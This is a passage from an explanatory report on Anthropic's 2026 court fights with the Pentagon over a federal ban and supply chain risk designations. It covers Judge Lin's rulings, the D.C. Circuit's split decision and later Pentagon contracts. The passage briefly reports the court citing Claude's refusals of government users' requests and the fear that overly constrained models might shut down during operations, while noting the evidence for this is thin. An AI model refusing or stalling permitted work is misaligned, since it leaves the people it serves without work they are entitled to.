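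The public response also appeared in the app charts. NextDraft noted on 2 March that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the app store, and The Decoder reported later that week that Claude had temporarily ranked first among free downloads in Apple's app store. On 6 March Axios wrote of "a flood of new users" but gave no figure. Chart positions compare apps over a short period and do not measure how many people stopped using ChatGPT or whether the new Claude users stayed.

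Anthropic's revenue is an even weaker guide to public opinion. It reached an annual rate of about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks before, but about 80 per cent came from business customers. Goldman attributed the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding models.

Some investors were frustrated with Amodei's handling of the talks, and a person briefed on the matter told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem". But according to The Decoder's summary of the Reuters report, he could no longer appear to give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had come to Anthropic because of his stance.

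## What followed for each company in court and in contracts

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, it challenged three separate government measures. Trump and Hegseth had announced two of them a little over an hour apart, and Hegseth had formalised the third a few days later.

### Three measures against Anthropic

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency, including those with no military role, to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, and said the government would never do business with the company again. Agencies began to comply the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department officials were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

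Hegseth announced his own ban, under which no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it, and the lawyers refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

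The formal designation of 3 March was based on statute and was narrower in scope. It barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers. Amodei said at the time that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Congress passed one of them, 10 U.S.C. 3252, after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains left military computer systems open to attack. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Before Anthropic,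 no company had publicly received this designation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or deny its function. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before being excluded, but the Secretary can postpone both if national security urgently requires it. The Council on Foreign Relations counted one earlier public use of the 2018 act, against the software company Acronis AG in 2025.

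Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court, so it filed that challenge in California, together with its claims against Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. It had to sue without seeing all the government's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its appeal brief that Hegseth's written determination, dated 3 March, did not reach the company until 19 March.

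### Judge Lin's injunction and final ruling

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked all the measures before her while the case continued. The text, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, begins with her remark that the case touched on "an important public debate", which she did not try to settle. Her order returned Anthropic to its position before Trump's post, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

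In her final ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the legal test, Anthropic had to show that protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

Government lawyers argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been speaking publicly about how far the government should go in using advanced AI. She relied mainly on officials' own words to assess the government's motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

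The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This is a serious argument, since Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years and the Pentagon punished the company only after Anthropic refused the new terms. Judge Lin answered that the two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and recorded no supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press.

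Judge Lin's reasoning is most convincing for the two broadest measures. Anthropic's refusal to change its contract could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it cannot explain why nuclear regulators or the boot supplier's accountants had to stop using it. The government normally has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. She held that these measures went far beyond what a customer decides, and that they would fail even under the looser standard for customers.

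She also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. The company could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could access Claude on military systems.

The section 3252 designation failed for further reasons. Judge Lin read that law as covering covert sabotage, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The six identical notices Hegseth sent to congressional committees did not discuss a milder measure. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, saying a reorganisation had given his office the job. He was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which suggested to Judge Lin that he was justifying a decision already made.

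Anthropic lost one of its claims because it did not show that the president lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. A similar order without the retaliatory motive might survive. Judge Lin also wrote that the Pentagon "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling protects a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms and criticises them in public, but does not entitle it to a contract.

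Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Judge Lin allowed, but a weak justification for the wider boycott.

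### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation until the court had decided the case. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused. The panel said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", but it did not yet address the merits and decided only whose interests would suffer more in the meantime.

The judges refused to grant a stay but agreed to hear the case quickly. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could not recover, but considered this a limited financial risk to one company, whereas a stay would have forced the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

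The judges cited Amodei's leaked message to his staff against Anthropic. He had written that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store, which the judges took as a sign that Anthropic had gained from its refusal. They also cited his phrase "straight up lies" to show how far relations had broken down. They wrote that he had said this publicly, although he had written it to employees and Anthropic denied leaking it.

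After 8 April, Anthropic had temporary protection from one designation but not the other. The Pentagon could still keep the company out of military contracts under section 4713, regardless of the outcome of the California case.

At the hearing on 19 May, Karen Henderson, one of the three judges, said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more worried about future models, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The Pentagon could not learn how Claude's replacement would behave by testing the current model.

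### The 2–1 ruling for the government

On 25 September Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled for the government, and Henderson dissented. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 act. Anthropic argued that the word had to involve bad intent because it appeared in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority gave it a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

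On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held them irrelevant. It also held Anthropic's lack of a kill switch irrelevant, because the Pentagon would need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

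As evidence that the risk was real, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence for that prospect is thin. The refusals described in the California case came from the ordinary commercial Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not object to the overseas use. But the majority asked only whether the Secretary could reasonably see a risk, and judges give him wide latitude on national security.

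The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Judge Lin had upheld a somewhat different claim, finding that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon during this dispute.

The majority held that any error in failing to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent the company its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. This reasoning offers suppliers little reassurance, because Hegseth had already said publicly that his decision was final. Judge Lin had quoted an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself refused to presume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. In that case, the Pentagon had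 labelled Hesai a Chinese military company under another law.

### Henderson's dissent and what it means for OpenAI

Henderson thought Congress wrote the 2018 act against "nefarious actors". In her view, to "manipulate" a product meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", so the act did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case states that she believed Anthropic did fit the definition, but the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her dissent show the opposite.

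She also warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

If training a model to refuse requests counts as manipulation, then blocking requests with OpenAI's classifiers surely does too, and the company's good motives would not change that. But the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's safeguards, so Hegseth currently has no reason to call them a risk. Even though OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard, he or a successor could change that judgment after a dispute over what the safeguards may block.

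### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different definitions. An open disagreement over contract terms may count as manipulation by "any person" without counting as subversion by "an adversary". According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Result by late November 2026 |
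|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies | Judge Lin found it retaliatory and granted an injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings | Any company doing business with the military | Judge Lin found that it had no legal basis |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers for national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | Pentagon contractors and subcontractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

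The different definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Both considered Michael's memorandum, but Judge Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to its refusal of the contract terms. Both motives may have been present. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, while officials' anger at its public criticism better explains the boycott and the insults. If so, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the measure that was easiest to defend, while Judge Lin also reviewed the two that were hardest to defend.

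On 13 October Anthropic asked all active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

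The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse noted that the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent.

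### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately, and American forces kept using it in the war with Iran during the six-month phase-out. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told military units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. Anthropic complained to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for itself while forbidding contractors to use it.

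The D.C. Circuit wrote on 8 April that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude. In California, however, government lawyers opposed a permanent injunction partly by arguing that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The two statements may refer to different contracts, since Anthropic also sold to civilian agencies.

The Pentagon has said that it has stopped using Anthropic's products, but news reports in the California court record seem to conflict with that. They say the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around the time the company announced it on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity work. If the NSA kept using Mythos, the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's products was incomplete.

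Amodei also met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. Judge Lin treated these contacts as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The contacts also suggest that a supplier can keep some access to the government after a public break if the government badly wants its model.

### The May agreements and Senator Warren's questions

By 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies, ending its dependence on one supplier for classified networks. The agreements permit lawful operational use, which sounds much like the standard in Hegseth's January memorandum. Anthropic had lost its strongest bargaining advantage, which was that it made the only model available for classified work.

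OpenAI had gained a place in that work, but so had its rivals. The Pentagon published almost no details of the agreements, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's specific limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons still applied or whether more general wording had replaced them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in her letter of 6 July whether the wording OpenAI published in February had been kept, and whether the Pentagon had given other companies terms it did not offer Anthropic. She requested answers by 20 July, but no reply appears to be public.

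If another company obtained a limit that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, it would be harder to believe that Hegseth excluded Anthropic simply for insisting on such limits. OpenAI would have to rely on its technical safeguards to enforce its red lines if its February wording has disappeared.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated the damage to its 2026 revenue from the government's measures at "multiple billions of dollars". It told Judge Lin that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food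 and Drug Administration, a non-military agency.

Anthropic's losses are uncertain. In September Reuters reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. But the estimate Anthropic gave Judge Lin assumed that every measure would take effect, and her injunction blocked most of them within a month. The government argued that Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring proved it had suffered little. Judge Lin answered that this growth came after she had intervened, so it could not show what the full punishment would have done.

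The surviving designation may still drive away customers it does not legally affect. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. If many companies do this, they will bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

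Trade groups told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The next company that wants a usage restriction will have to consider that it could lose other customers as well as the contract. It may therefore give way even if its restriction is sensible, or keep its objections private.

The judges did not decide whether the restrictions were sensible. Judge Lin did not have to find that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because the First Amendment also protects mistaken opinions. The D.C. Circuit majority was reviewing only the Secretary's power to exclude a supplier, so it could rule without finding that the Pentagon would use AI responsibly. No court has interpreted OpenAI's clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly accused the other of breaking them.
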